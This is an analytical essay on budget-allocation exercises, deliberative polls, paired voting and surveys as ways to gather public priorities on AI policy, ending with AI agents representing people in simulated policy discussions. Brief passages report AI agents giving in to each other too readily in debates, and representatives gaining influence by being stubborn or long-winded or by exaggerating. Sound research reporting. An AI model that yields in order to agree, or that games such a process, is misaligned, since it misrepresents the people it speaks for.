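Deliberative polls require far more work from organisers and participants than a token question does. For the American part of the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 968 and assigned the other 389 to the control group. Fewer than one in ten of those interviewed, 393 people, deliberated over a weekend. Automated moderation saves the cost of hiring a moderator for every ten people, and Fishkin's group argues that it could allow very large numbers to deliberate,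 but organisers still have to recruit participants, prepare the briefing and find experts.

People who give up a weekend to discuss AI may differ from those who don't. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov weighted the results to match the population in characteristics such as age and education, but that doesn't correct for an unusual interest in technology. The control group helps because its members had also said they were interested. However, 61% of them completed the second survey, while only 41% of those invited to deliberate turned up, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

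The number of participants can also make the results look more precise than they are. With a simple random sample of 319, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But people who talk in the same group influence one another, so their answers aren't independent. If groups have m members and the correlation between members' answers is r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

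If participants are in groups of 10 and answers within a group have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 319 participants give about as much precision as 168 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 7.6 points. For the 52 people in the Colorado sample, the margin is almost 14 points even before adjusting for groups. A token game can reach thousands of people who answer independently, so it's better suited to comparing regions or finding small differences between options.

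### The public that didn't deliberate

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if a deliberative poll changes participants' minds, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and have no reason to feel represented by it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* offers three replies. First, the poll estimates what the whole public would think under good conditions, and a representative sample includes everyone in that sense. Second, journalists and advocates can spread the participants' reasons to everyone else. Third, far more people could take part if software moderated the discussions.

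The first reply is reasonable if the organiser reports the result as a hypothetical, but it doesn't justify telling people that the result is what they want now. The second and third are mostly hopes. In 2023, 54% of American participants thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. When the lab surveyed a new American sample for the 2025 forum, only 38% thought so before deliberating. Public opinion had moved away from the earlier participants' conclusion.

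Changes of opinion also have to last for a government to rely on them. Fishkin's group surveyed both samples in the climate poll again after a year. In an earlier face-to-face poll, the group found that deliberation still affected people's voting intentions a year later, apparently by making them more engaged in public life. That doesn't show that changes in their ratings of particular policies last, since someone could remain more engaged and still drift back to their original view of nuclear power.

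### Allocating before and after discussion

The most direct way to combine the methods is to have people divide a budget, discuss it and divide it again. CHAT (Choosing Healthplans All Together), an established health care exercise developed by Marion Danis and Susan Goold, works roughly like this. Participants get markers to spend on health insurance benefits, but too few to choose everything. They choose a plan alone, then in small groups, then as one large group, and finally alone again. Because better benefits use more markers, the task is closer to a knapsack ballot than to a game in which every option takes the same number of tokens.

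The final individual round is essential for measurement because a plan that a group agrees on may be a compromise that nobody prefers. Comparing each person's allocations in the first and last rounds shows how the discussion changed their priorities.

Suppose Ana and Ben discuss the cybersecurity priorities and then divide their tokens again:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55, 25, 15, 5 | 45, 25, 20, 10 |
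| Ben | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 35, 30, 25, 10 |
| Average | 42.5, 27.5, 22.5, 7.5 | 40, 27.5, 22.5, 10 |

The gap between Ana and Ben falls from 25 tokens to 10, but the average changes by only 2.5. An organiser who published just the averages would conclude that the discussion had done almost nothing. The smaller gap doesn't prove real agreement either, because Ana and Ben might have moved closer to be polite. If they gave the same post-discussion answers a month later, learning would be a more likely explanation.

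A control group would also have to divide its tokens twice, because answers can change between two attempts even without discussion. Van Til and colleagues' students, for example, changed their answers when the list was rearranged.

Ratings from deliberative polls suggest that deliberation doesn't always bring groups closer together. Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together in 2023. In the forum on glasses, the ratings of urban, suburban and rural Americans differed significantly on ten proposals before deliberation and only two afterwards. But the number of proposals on which ratings differed significantly by education rose from one to seven. People with more schooling may have taken different lessons from the same briefing, or felt more confident about disagreeing. Groups could also diverge in how they allocate tokens, so an organiser should report the spread of allocations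 as well as the average.

### Exposure to manipulation

One person's exaggeration has little effect under either method when the sample is large. Participants can have more influence by persuading others during discussion. Getting three people to raise their ratings from 5 to 8 has three times the effect of giving a 10 instead of an honest 7. Persuasion is a legitimate part of deliberation, but it can also reward people for making things up. The experts can correct some false claims if they hear about them.

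Random selection protects both methods equally well against organised groups if they use the same sample, but the protection is weaker when most people decline the invitation. Suppose 2% of the public support a campaign. If 90% of invited supporters accept, compared with 10% of everyone else, supporters will make up about 16% of the participants. A short token game that most people agree to complete would be less exposed to this problem, but more exposed to fake participants, because an AI agent can fill in a form more easily than it can take part in a weekend of video discussions.

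The organiser can influence a deliberative poll in more ways than a token game, and when the two are combined, both the briefing and the list of options can affect the result. The organiser could test for a slanted briefing by giving randomly chosen groups different versions, such as one written by AI companies and one written by their critics. If the groups' final allocations were similar, that would be much better evidence than a control group alone can provide that the choice of briefing hadn't decided the result.

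## What have AI policy consultations and surveys asked so far?

Participants in the deliberative forums on AI mostly rated proposals. In other exercises, people selected themes from a list, chose between pairs of statements or policies, or voted with tokens. These formats record different things, so if "safety" comes first in two exercises, the results may not reflect the same priority.

### Selecting up to four themes

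In 2026 the United Nations invited written submissions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups that met in Geneva in July. The submission from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reproduces the UN's questions. One question listed seven themes, and respondents could select up to four as their priorities:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
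- capacity-building, which includes helping developing countries gain computing power and skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability, meaning that different countries' approaches to governance work together
- human rights
- transparency and accountability, with people overseeing AI systems
- open-source software, data and AI models

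This is a K-approval ballot with K = 4. It is quick to complete, but respondents face few hard choices because they can select more than half the themes. If everyone selects four, the average theme has 57% support, so a theme can have majority support and still be less popular than average.

*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports the main results. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency and the broad "implications" theme also ranked high. The press release ranks the themes but doesn't give the margins, so safety's lead could be large or tiny.

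Even with the margins, selections wouldn't show how much respondents cared about each theme. Suppose 100 organisations answer. Seventy select safety, but each would give it only 10 tokens out of 100. Fifty select capacity-building, and each would give it 60. If organisations would give nothing to a theme they didn't select, safety leads by 70 selections to 50, but capacity-building receives an average of 30 tokens and safety only 7.

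The wording of the question makes the selections harder to interpret. The UN asked which themes reflected respondents' priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". An organisation might think one theme is the most urgent for the world but be much better equipped to work on another. The OECD explained that its selection reflected its "potential contribution" to the Dialogue, which is a sensible answer but doesn't show which themes it thinks matter most.

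Respondents may also care a great deal about a theme they don't select. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a submission on behalf of a network that promotes public participation in AI, selected capacity-building, implications, interoperability and transparency, but not human rights. A later answer described human rights as a "cross-cutting foundation" for the other themes. In a count of selections, this submission looks the same as one from an organisation that doesn't care about human rights. Rating each theme separately would have revealed the difference, but allocating tokens might not have, since a respondent who sees human rights as part of every other theme could reasonably give human rights none.

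### The UN's list of themes

The themes also differ in breadth. When the UN asked respondents to name issues missing from the list, the OECD replied that the implications theme would cover most of them. A respondent could select that theme out of concern about unemployment, endangered languages or almost anything else, so readers can infer little from its popularity about what respondents want the UN to do.

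For the Dialogue itself, the United Nations grouped the seven themes into four clusters: safety and interoperability, capacity-building and open-source software, human rights and transparency, and implications on its own. According to CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations that made a joint submission, the draft clusters came out after the form.

An organiser can't measure support for a cluster of themes by adding up the selections of each theme. If respondents picked four of the seven themes at random, 57% would select implications, but 86% would select at least one theme from any given pair, so pairs would look more popular than single themes even though nobody had a preference. This is a version of the menu effects found in budget exercises, and organisers should therefore settle the categories before collecting answers.

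Some views didn't fit any of the listed themes. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticise the Dialogue for assuming that wider access to AI is desirable and that a lack of access is a problem to solve. A respondent who shared these doubts could explain them in writing, but the count would not include them because no theme matched.

Open questions can bring up ideas that the organiser missed, but they are a poor measure of how many people support those ideas. ITU describes continuing the Dialogue as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for it. The other respondents may have agreed without thinking to mention it, or they may not have cared.

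The results also describe only those who chose to respond. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of respondent. The UN was right to compare groups, because a single total would have depended heavily on which groups sent the most submissions. But an open call can't show what the public in any region wants, and it is vulnerable to the organised campaigns discussed earlier.

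### Voting on pairs of statements

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran an exercise on the risks of large language models. OpenAI had agreed to hear the results. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, took part (Citizens Foundation, *AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023).

Participants saw two statements at a time about what they might want to ensure when "making AI safe for the public", and chose one. They could also add their own statements for others to vote on. After moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 136 statements remained, 44 of them written by participants.

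A pool of that size contains 9,180 possible pairs. Someone who voted on 50 of them would see about half of one per cent, so the organisers had to combine many people's votes to produce a ranking. The simplest method is to calculate how often voters choose each statement when it appears. If a statement about misinformation appears in 200 pairs and voters choose it in 140, it scores 70%. More elaborate methods also account for the popularity of the statements it was paired with.

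Paired voting can handle far more options than a token game, because choosing between two statements is much easier than dividing 100 tokens among 136. It also prevents people from favouring everything, since they have to reject one statement in every pair.

Splitting a subject into several statements distorts the results less here than in a token game. If a statement about privacy wins 70% of the time, a second statement making the same point will also win about 70% of the time, and the first statement's win rate will barely change. In a token game, the two statements together would probably attract more tokens than one alone. Duplicates could still fill the top of the ranking and make one concern look like several, so the moderators' work mattered.

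However, a win doesn't show how strongly someone preferred a statement. Suppose two-thirds of participants slightly prefer statement A to all the others and consider statement B worthless. The remaining third would give B 90 tokens and like A next best. A loses only when someone from that third compares it with B, so it wins nearly all its comparisons, while B wins only about a third. In a token game with many options, B would average 30 tokens and might easily come first.

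### Five winning statements from participants

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, but fewer than a third of the whole pool. If a statement's origin made no difference, the chance of all five being theirs would be only about 0.3%. Citizens Foundation, which runs the voting platform, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda. This is plausible, and it supports the earlier suggestion that organisers should collect options from the public before they hand out tokens.

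There are other possible reasons, though. Participants may have expressed the same concerns in plainer language than the organisers did. Statements added late would also have had fewer votes, making them more likely to end up at the very top or bottom by luck. For example, a statement that would win 70% of its comparisons in the long run has about a 15% chance of winning at least nine of its first ten. An organiser could test for this by running a second round in which the leading statements from both sources receive equal numbers of votes.

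Overall, participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any single technical risk. They also worried about people relying too much on systems they don't understand, and about misuse such as misinformation and incitement to violence. These results help identify which subjects to study, but they don't show what participants would give up for any of them, because choosing one statement didn't reduce the money available for another.

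The opening phrase also limited the ranking. Everyone was completing a sentence about making AI safe, so the ranking could compare ways to do that but couldn't show how important safety was to people compared with, say, cheaper health care.

OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and met with six participants to discuss the results. It said it had considered the findings as part of its wider work on public input, but this statement did not commit it to acting on the ranking.

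### Choosing and rating the same policies

Most surveys use either choices or ratings, so it is hard to tell how the format affects the answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used both formats for the same proposals. Its survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with at least 2,000 in each country.

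In their conjoint experiment, each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals combined three features at random. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
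| Who develops the regulation | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred, then rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, which means they chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals. These figures understate how often they preferred safety when choosing directly between the two. In three-sevenths of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could choose only half of the proposals in those pairs, which pulls both figures towards 50%. In the remaining four-sevenths, the gap works out at 12 ÷ 4/7 = 21 points, or roughly 60% to 40%.

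The preferences for governments over technology firms and for international over national regulation were about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety.

The ratings put the features in the same order, but even the less preferred ones averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Respondents tended to support proposals to promote innovation, though they supported proposals to promote safety more.

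Choices alone would have hidden that broad support. A respondent who rates two proposals 7 and 6 has to reject the second, just like one who rates them 2 and 1, so only the ratings distinguish the two respondents.

This experiment also helps test the complaint that ratings hide priorities. On average, the ratings still showed the order of respondents' priorities. But respondents rated each pair side by side, immediately after choosing between the two, and probably tried to be consistent. People who rate a list of policies without choosing between them first might give them more similar ratings.

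Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' approaches, particularly the US emphasis on innovation and self-regulation, are out of line with what citizens want. Respondents' choices support this as a claim about which policies people would prefer, but their ratings suggest a milder conclusion, since people can support a policy that isn't their favourite.

### Average effects and individual priorities

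A 60% to 40% result can come from very different populations. In one, 60% of people always choose safety and 40% always choose innovation. In another, everyone slightly prefers safety but chooses the safety proposal only 60% of the time, because they often care more about who makes the rules. A government would face a serious conflict in the first population and hardly any in the second.

The 60% isn't a share of a budget either. Someone who would spend 51% of the money on safety and someone who would spend 99% might both choose safety every time. To find out how much people want to spend, researchers would have to include amounts in the proposals, as Barnes and colleagues did with taxes and public spending, or ask people to divide a total.

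Averages across countries can also hide disagreement. Safety had a clear lead in six countries, and its lead was largest in the UK, Germany and the US. Safety also led in China, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). Countries differed more on the other features. Brazilians slightly preferred regulation by technology firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, both the reverse of the overall result.

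Opinions varied within countries too. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs favoured it less strongly than others. Open consultations could therefore underestimate public support for safety if these groups are more likely to respond.

The wording of the options may have led more respondents to favor safety. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions both a beneficiary and a danger, whereas "technological innovation in AI" doesn't say who would benefit or how. Lundgren and Tallberg considered the risk that innovation would seem more abstract, and opened each set of pairs with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. This probably reduced the problem, but measuring the labels' effect would require varying them at random, for example by giving some respondents "innovation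 that improves people's health and incomes".

Forcing respondents to choose can also create a conflict that governments don't face. A country could adopt one policy to make AI safer and another to encourage innovation, and the ratings suggest that many of them would welcome both.

### Voting with tokens on AI design

The experiments in *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, came closer to a token game. The 183 participants were from groups that AI developers often overlook, including blind people in the United States and residents of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The experiments dealt with product design rather than public policy. Participants considered how an image generator should respond to a vague request such as "a nurse is helping a CEO", which can produce stereotyped pictures.

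Participants discussed the problem with a chatbot and with one another. They then used tokens to vote on four options. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned them to ranked or quadratic voting, and to an equal or unequal distribution of tokens. In the unequal version, 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens. In a group of 25, five people would each hold 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 20.

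The table shows the average percentage of tokens that the 102 participants in the first round gave each option. The rows don't add up to 100, perhaps because some people left tokens unused.

| Voting method and tokens | Keep the current model | Use more information about the user | Track and apply user preferences | Add tags to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
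| Quadratic, unequal | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Ranked, equal | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| Ranked, unequal | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |

Sharma and colleagues report that different arrangements led to different winners, but in these averages tracking user preferences comes first in all four groups. Second place goes to tags under quadratic voting and to more user information under ranked voting. When they analysed the two factors without an interaction, the voting method had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02), but the token distribution did not (p = 0.63).

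The averages and the official winners can differ because an average of percentages counts everyone equally, while the vote gives more weight to people with more tokens. If the five people with most of the tokens all prefer tags, tags can win even though most participants prefer something else. Quadratic voting reduces their advantage but doesn't remove it, since someone with 16 times as many credits can still cast four times as many votes on one option.

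The same arithmetic applies to any AI consultation that gives some participants more tokens, for instance because they have more expertise. The voting method can reduce their extra influence but not remove it, so the organiser would have to justify it on other grounds.

Participants who used quadratic voting rated the method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale than those who used ranked voting did (p = 0.04), but they gave the process a lower score for participatory democracy. Sharma and colleagues tested more than 20 such opinions, so one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Participants were also unusually familiar with AI, since about half used an AI assistant almost every day.

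The experiment shows that people can vote with tokens on a question about AI, and that the voting method can affect the lower rankings. It doesn't show which method measured people's priorities more accurately, because it didn't compare the votes with behaviour that required a real sacrifice. It also had no version in which people divided tokens at equal prices, which is the most important comparison for a token game.

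### Safety against different rivals

Safety did well in both the UN consultation and the seven-country survey, but the alternatives differed. The UN's list included capacity-building and human rights but not innovation, while Lundgren and Tallberg's survey set safety against innovation and had no option for capacity-building or human rights.

A government official could therefore put capacity-building first on the UN's form and choose safety over innovation in the survey. Someone else could select safety on the form but innovation in the survey. Neither would be inconsistent, and combining their form and survey answers wouldn't show how either person ranks innovation against capacity-building or how much money they would give each.

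An organiser could learn more by asking people to divide 100 tokens among all the options at once, though the result would still depend on how many options the list split safety into.

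## What happened when people divided an AI safety budget?

In a study published in November 2026, Anthis and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could represent people in policy discussions. But participants also played an ordinary token game before and after each process, so the study is the closest thing yet to a test of budget allocation exercises on AI governance.

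### From rules to budgets

An experiment with written rules led the researchers to use budgets. It had 368 personas, which are character sketches played by a language model, and each had its own AI representative. In each of 1,000 simulated discussions, five representatives agreed on three to ten rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. Each persona had already named the rule it most wanted. Personas found that rule 90% of the time in their own group's policy and 69% of the time in a policy from a group that didn't include them.

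A list of up to ten rules has room for a favourite from each of five people, so nobody has to give anything up. AI agents may also be too quick to agree. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which language models gave in to one another during debates and settled on answers too early, and attributes this largely to training that discourages confrontation. That research measured accuracy, but the same tendency could make agents agree too easily on policies. Dividing a budget gives agents something to disagree about, though it doesn't remove the tendency.

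### Four priorities for AI in biology

Anthis and colleagues wrote four priorities for each of six topics: biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy. The table paraphrases the four for biological research and suggests what money could buy under each.

| Priority | Description | What money could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | AI developers are responsible if other people use their AI to make bioweapons | Investigations and court cases |
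| Freedom | Scientists can use AI in biology without tight restrictions | Very little |
| Innovation | Companies and governments develop AI to find treatments and solve problems in biology | Research |
| Restrictions | Tight limits on AI in biology make it harder to create bioweapons | Inspectors |

Only innovation is an obvious spending item. Freedom is mostly the absence of rules, which costs almost nothing, and it conflicts with restrictions. Someone who gives 30% to freedom and 30% to restrictions might want moderate limits on all research, or strict limits on dangerous viruses and none on cancer drugs. A government couldn't tell from the numbers which of these the person wanted.

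The list for the economy has a similar problem. It includes higher taxes on AI companies, which would raise money, and a universal basic income, which could use up almost any budget. The survey asked people how they would "divide the funding", but their answers are closer to votes on which priorities matter most, as with liability and standards.

The researchers chose the wording partly for balance, so the answers can't show the public's priorities. The researchers report how much participants' allocations changed, but not the average share each priority received.

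### Three ways to take part

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, 68 failed an attention check and were left out. Each participant tried three processes in random order, with a different topic each time:

- *Direct discussion.* The participant joined a group chat with AI agents that played members of the public, governments and companies.
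- *AI representative.* An AI agent interviewed the participant, then argued for their views in a chat with other AI agents.
- *Single AI.* A policy-writing AI interviewed the participant, read its interviews with AI personas and worked out a budget by itself.

In the two processes with a group chat, the policy-writing AI proposed a budget after each of three rounds of messages. The discussions were brief because the AI agents were told to keep most messages to 20 words or fewer.

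Before and after each process, participants divided 100 points among the four priorities. They also rated the importance of the topic and the strength of their opinions from 1 to 7. Those ratings would help distinguish between people like Carla and Dev, who divide their tokens identically but don't care equally about the subject.

Participants changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an AI representative spoke for them (p = 0.004). It's hard to say how much of either change came from learning, because no control group divided the same budget twice with nothing in between. Random variation in people's answers raises both averages, because increases and decreases both count as change. It should affect both processes equally, though, so it can't easily explain the 1.5-point gap.

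Participants may also have anchored on the three proposed budgets they saw before giving their second answer. The policy-writing AI had instructions to move at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions, unless the group clearly favoured the current version. So the changes from one proposal to the next didn't always reflect a change in anyone's opinion.

### Satisfaction and fairness

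At the end, participants compared the three processes and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers also measured satisfaction during and after each process, and assessed perceived fairness by asking participants questions such as whether they had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias.

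The table shows how much each process outperformed the single AI, in standard deviations. The last column shows how much of direct discussion's advantage the representative achieved.

| Measure | AI representative | Direct discussion | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, final comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
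| Fairness, questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise the 68% for satisfaction and the 82% for fairness. The 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction results, and a cautious reader might say that representatives achieved about half of the advantage. The fairness result is stronger because the difference between representatives and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

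Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. One complained that "my agent was steamrolled". People who already liked AI were more satisfied with all three processes, so a public that is warier of AI than Prolific users might be less satisfied. 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate AI representatives to influence the result.

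These scores help indicate whether people would accept such a process, but they are weak evidence that its results are valid, because people can enjoy a process that inaccurately records what they want.

### The similarity between a wish and a result

The researchers ran thousands of discussions without humans to find out whether representatives changed the budgets. In each discussion, five personas stated their preferred budgets, their five representatives argued, and a policy-writing AI produced the final budget. The researchers then scored the final budget's similarity to each persona's preferred budget as 100 minus the gap between the two, calculated as it was for Ana and Ben.

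Suppose a persona called Rosa has these preferences on biological research:

| | Accountability | Freedom | Innovation | Restrictions | Similarity to Rosa's wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's wish | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Her group's final budget | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Another group's final budget | 27 | 22 | 34 | 17 | 69 |

For her own group, the differences are 15, 15, 10 and 10, which add up to 50. The gap is half of that, 25, so the similarity is 75. For the other group, the differences add up to 62, so the gap is 31 and the similarity is 69.

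These invented budgets are close to the real averages. In a follow-up with 6,000 discussions, where all the representatives were models from Google's Gemini family, the final budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to a persona's wish. Budgets on the same topic from groups that didn't include the persona scored 68.8. This 6.2-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is small in practice. In Rosa's case, having a representative in the discussion moved each priority by only two to four points.

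A score of 75 isn't impressive by itself either, because an even split of 25 for each priority would also score 75 for similarity to Rosa's wish, without any discussion. The comparison with other groups is therefore more useful.

The difference is small partly because five personas shared each budget. If the policy-writing AI had averaged their wishes, each persona would account for a fifth of the result, so its distance from the result would be four-fifths of its distance from the average of the other four. Other groups' budgets, which can stand in for that average, were 31.2 points away. Four-fifths of 31.2 is 25.0, which gives a similarity of 75.0, almost exactly what the researchers found.

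So the interviews and arguments gave a typical persona about as much influence as a plain mean would. An organiser who only wants everyone's numbers to count could average them in a spreadsheet. The case for AI representatives therefore depends on other benefits, such as the reasons they raise or their ability to discuss technical subjects. Each person would have less effect in a larger group. With 1,000 people and a plain mean, the difference would be about 0.03 points instead of 6.2.

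### Instructions that increased influence

Some representatives did better than others because the researchers randomly varied their instructions and speaking order. The table shows the effects in the follow-up. A positive number means the final budget came closer to what the persona wanted.

| Difference between representatives | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Each 10 extra words per message | +0.36 |
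| Each step less cooperative, on a scale from 1 to 10 | +0.34 |
| Each place later in the speaking order | +0.44 |
| Arguing for the persona's exact percentages, compared with no instruction about numbers | +2.45 |
| Arguing for exaggerated percentages, compared with no instruction about numbers | +2.12 |
| Each step more analytical, on a scale from 1 to 10 | −0.01 |

All of these were statistically significant except the last. They are small on a 100-point scale, but the average benefit of being in the group was only 6.2 points. Representatives with no instruction about numbers brought the budget 4.7 points closer to their persona's wish than other groups' budgets were. Those that argued for exact percentages brought it 7.1 points closer, about 50% more. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3 points.

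The advantage of stating exact numbers is fairly harmless, because doing so tells the group what the person wants, and an organiser could give everyone the same advantage by sharing their allocations. The rewards for being stubborn and long-winded are more troubling. Anthis and colleagues warn that people who know about these rewards could exploit them. If everyone did, the advantages would largely cancel out, and the discussions would become longer and less pleasant.

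Analytical arguments made no difference, which is a little discouraging. However, the instruction changed the style of argument from simple emotional appeals to step-by-step reasoning, and an emotional appeal can still contain a good reason.

Representatives that exaggerated did no better than those that argued honestly. The researchers told some representatives to wait for the first proposed budget and then demand a bigger change than their persona wanted. If the persona wanted 60% for a priority and the proposal gave it 40%, for example, the representative would demand 100%. These representatives ended up 0.3 points further from their persona's wish than those that argued for the true percentages, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The estimate is precise enough that a worthwhile gain from exaggerating is unlikely.

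Under the mean, by contrast, Hana gained a great deal by reporting 100 tokens instead of 60. A mean counts an extreme number in full, whereas an AI that reads the discussion can treat it as a bargaining position. Other explanations are less flattering to the AI. The exaggerators lost a round by waiting, and they may have exaggerated less because all representatives were instructed never to attribute a view to someone who hadn't expressed it. The experiment also tried only one tactic against one policy-writing AI, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that a strategyproof rule does.

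The AI that wrote the policy could itself be a source of bias. Later speakers may have done better because they could answer everyone else, or because the AI gave too much weight to what it had read last. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise written opinions from the American public, and found that the order of the opinions biased the summaries and that minority views tended to be under-represented. A policy-writing AI with the same weakness could underfund a priority that only a few participants cared about, and its work would be harder to check than a mean.

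The choice of representative also mattered. The most influential Gemini model beat the least influential by 1.3 points. The gap was wider in the main experiment, which used models from different companies. People who could afford a better agent might therefore get more of what they want.

### Simulated company and missing comparisons

Each participant was the only human in the discussion, so the experiment shows how people respond to AI agents, not how they would deliberate with one another. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having an AI representative with joining a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human discussion.

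AI agents seem to be poor substitutes for a real public. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built agents from the survey records of 498 South Koreans to imitate a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real participants with an opinion, support for finishing them barely changed during the final session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. The agents ended with a majority for stopping under all six language models tested. In simulated debates on other subjects, groups of agents reached nearly the same positions whether or not they could see one another's messages. Anthis and colleagues accept that their personas are unlikely to match any real population. The findings on influence therefore describe how AI representatives behave, and different conduct might be influential in a discussion among people.

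The representatives in this study also had the advantage of having interviewed their participants about the topic, which might not happen in wider use. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents can join discussions using only what they already know about their users. Opinions written this way were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 is the maximum. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. But AI representatives are appealing because they could attend far more discussions than people have time for, which would tempt organisers to skip the interviews. If the resulting budgets were also more alike, the similarity would look like public agreement.

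No group rated the four priorities instead of dividing a budget, so the study can't show whether the budget revealed disagreements that ratings would have hidden. The personas' easy agreement on rules suggests it may have, but those discussions were about AI swarms, which none of the six budget lists covered. The change of subject may explain some of the extra disagreement over budgets.

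## How should an AI policy consultation use a budget exercise, and when should it not?

Before using a budget exercise, an organiser should work out what one token would buy. If 100 tokens stand for £20 million, one token is £200,000, which might pay two inspectors for a year. If the organiser can't explain what one more token would change for an option, that option probably doesn't belong in the exercise.

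### Decisions that suit tokens

Asking people to divide tokens suits research grants, inspectors, training and public computing because a government can buy a little more or less of each. Consultations usually need to ask about bans, rights and liability rules in a different way.

| Decision | What a token would mean | A better question, if needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on grants, inspectors, training or computing | A sum of money | None |
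| Whether to ban AI-generated political adverts | Very little, since a ban is either in force or not | For or against, and how strongly? |
| Whether people can have a human review an automated decision | Very little, since nobody can have 12% of a right | For or against, and in which cases? |
| Who pays when an AI system causes damage | Little, since most of the cost falls on companies and their insurers | Which of these versions, given their likely effects? |

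A budget exercise can be a poor fit even for spending decisions if the spending only works above a threshold. Suppose a laboratory for testing AI models needs at least 30 tokens to open. Half the participants give it 30 and the other half give it nothing. The average is 15, which is too little to open the laboratory and matches nobody's choice. The organiser should first ask participants whether to open the laboratory, then have them divide the remaining tokens.

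Options can also depend on one another. Inspectors who check AI licences are useful only if a law requires licences. A participant who would give the inspectors 40 tokens with that law and none without it can't answer until the organiser says which laws to assume.

People can't express opposition with tokens either, and averaging can hide it. If 60% of people give 25 tokens to AI cameras for the police, and the other 40% give nothing because they consider the cameras dangerous and don't want any, the average is 15, which looks like mild support.

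A fixed total is sometimes the wrong constraint. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different* describes a University of Maryland survey in which a representative sample of Americans drew up their own detailed federal budget. The overall majority reduced the deficit by $703 billion, a preference they could not have expressed by dividing 100 tokens.

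### Participatory value evaluation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed participatory value evaluation (PVE), which can handle policies whose main downside isn't financial. Participants see the options a government is considering, the estimated effects of each and a limit the government has to respect. They then recommend a package that fits within the limit, much as they would on a knapsack ballot.

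In *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) describe a PVE they ran in spring 2020, in which about 30,000 people in the Netherlands advised the government on which of eight COVID-19 restrictions to relax. The options included reopening the hospitality industry, reopening "contact professions" such as osteopathy and tattooing, and lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces.

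The limit was pressure on the health system. Participants saw how much each option would add to that pressure, and their package could not add more than 50% in total. They also saw estimates of deaths, lasting injuries and households losing income. They could advise against relaxing anything. Afterwards they explained their choices and named any options they thought the government should rule out, so the results showed opposition as well as support. In the representative sample, 20% recommended reopening hospitality and 45% opposed it.

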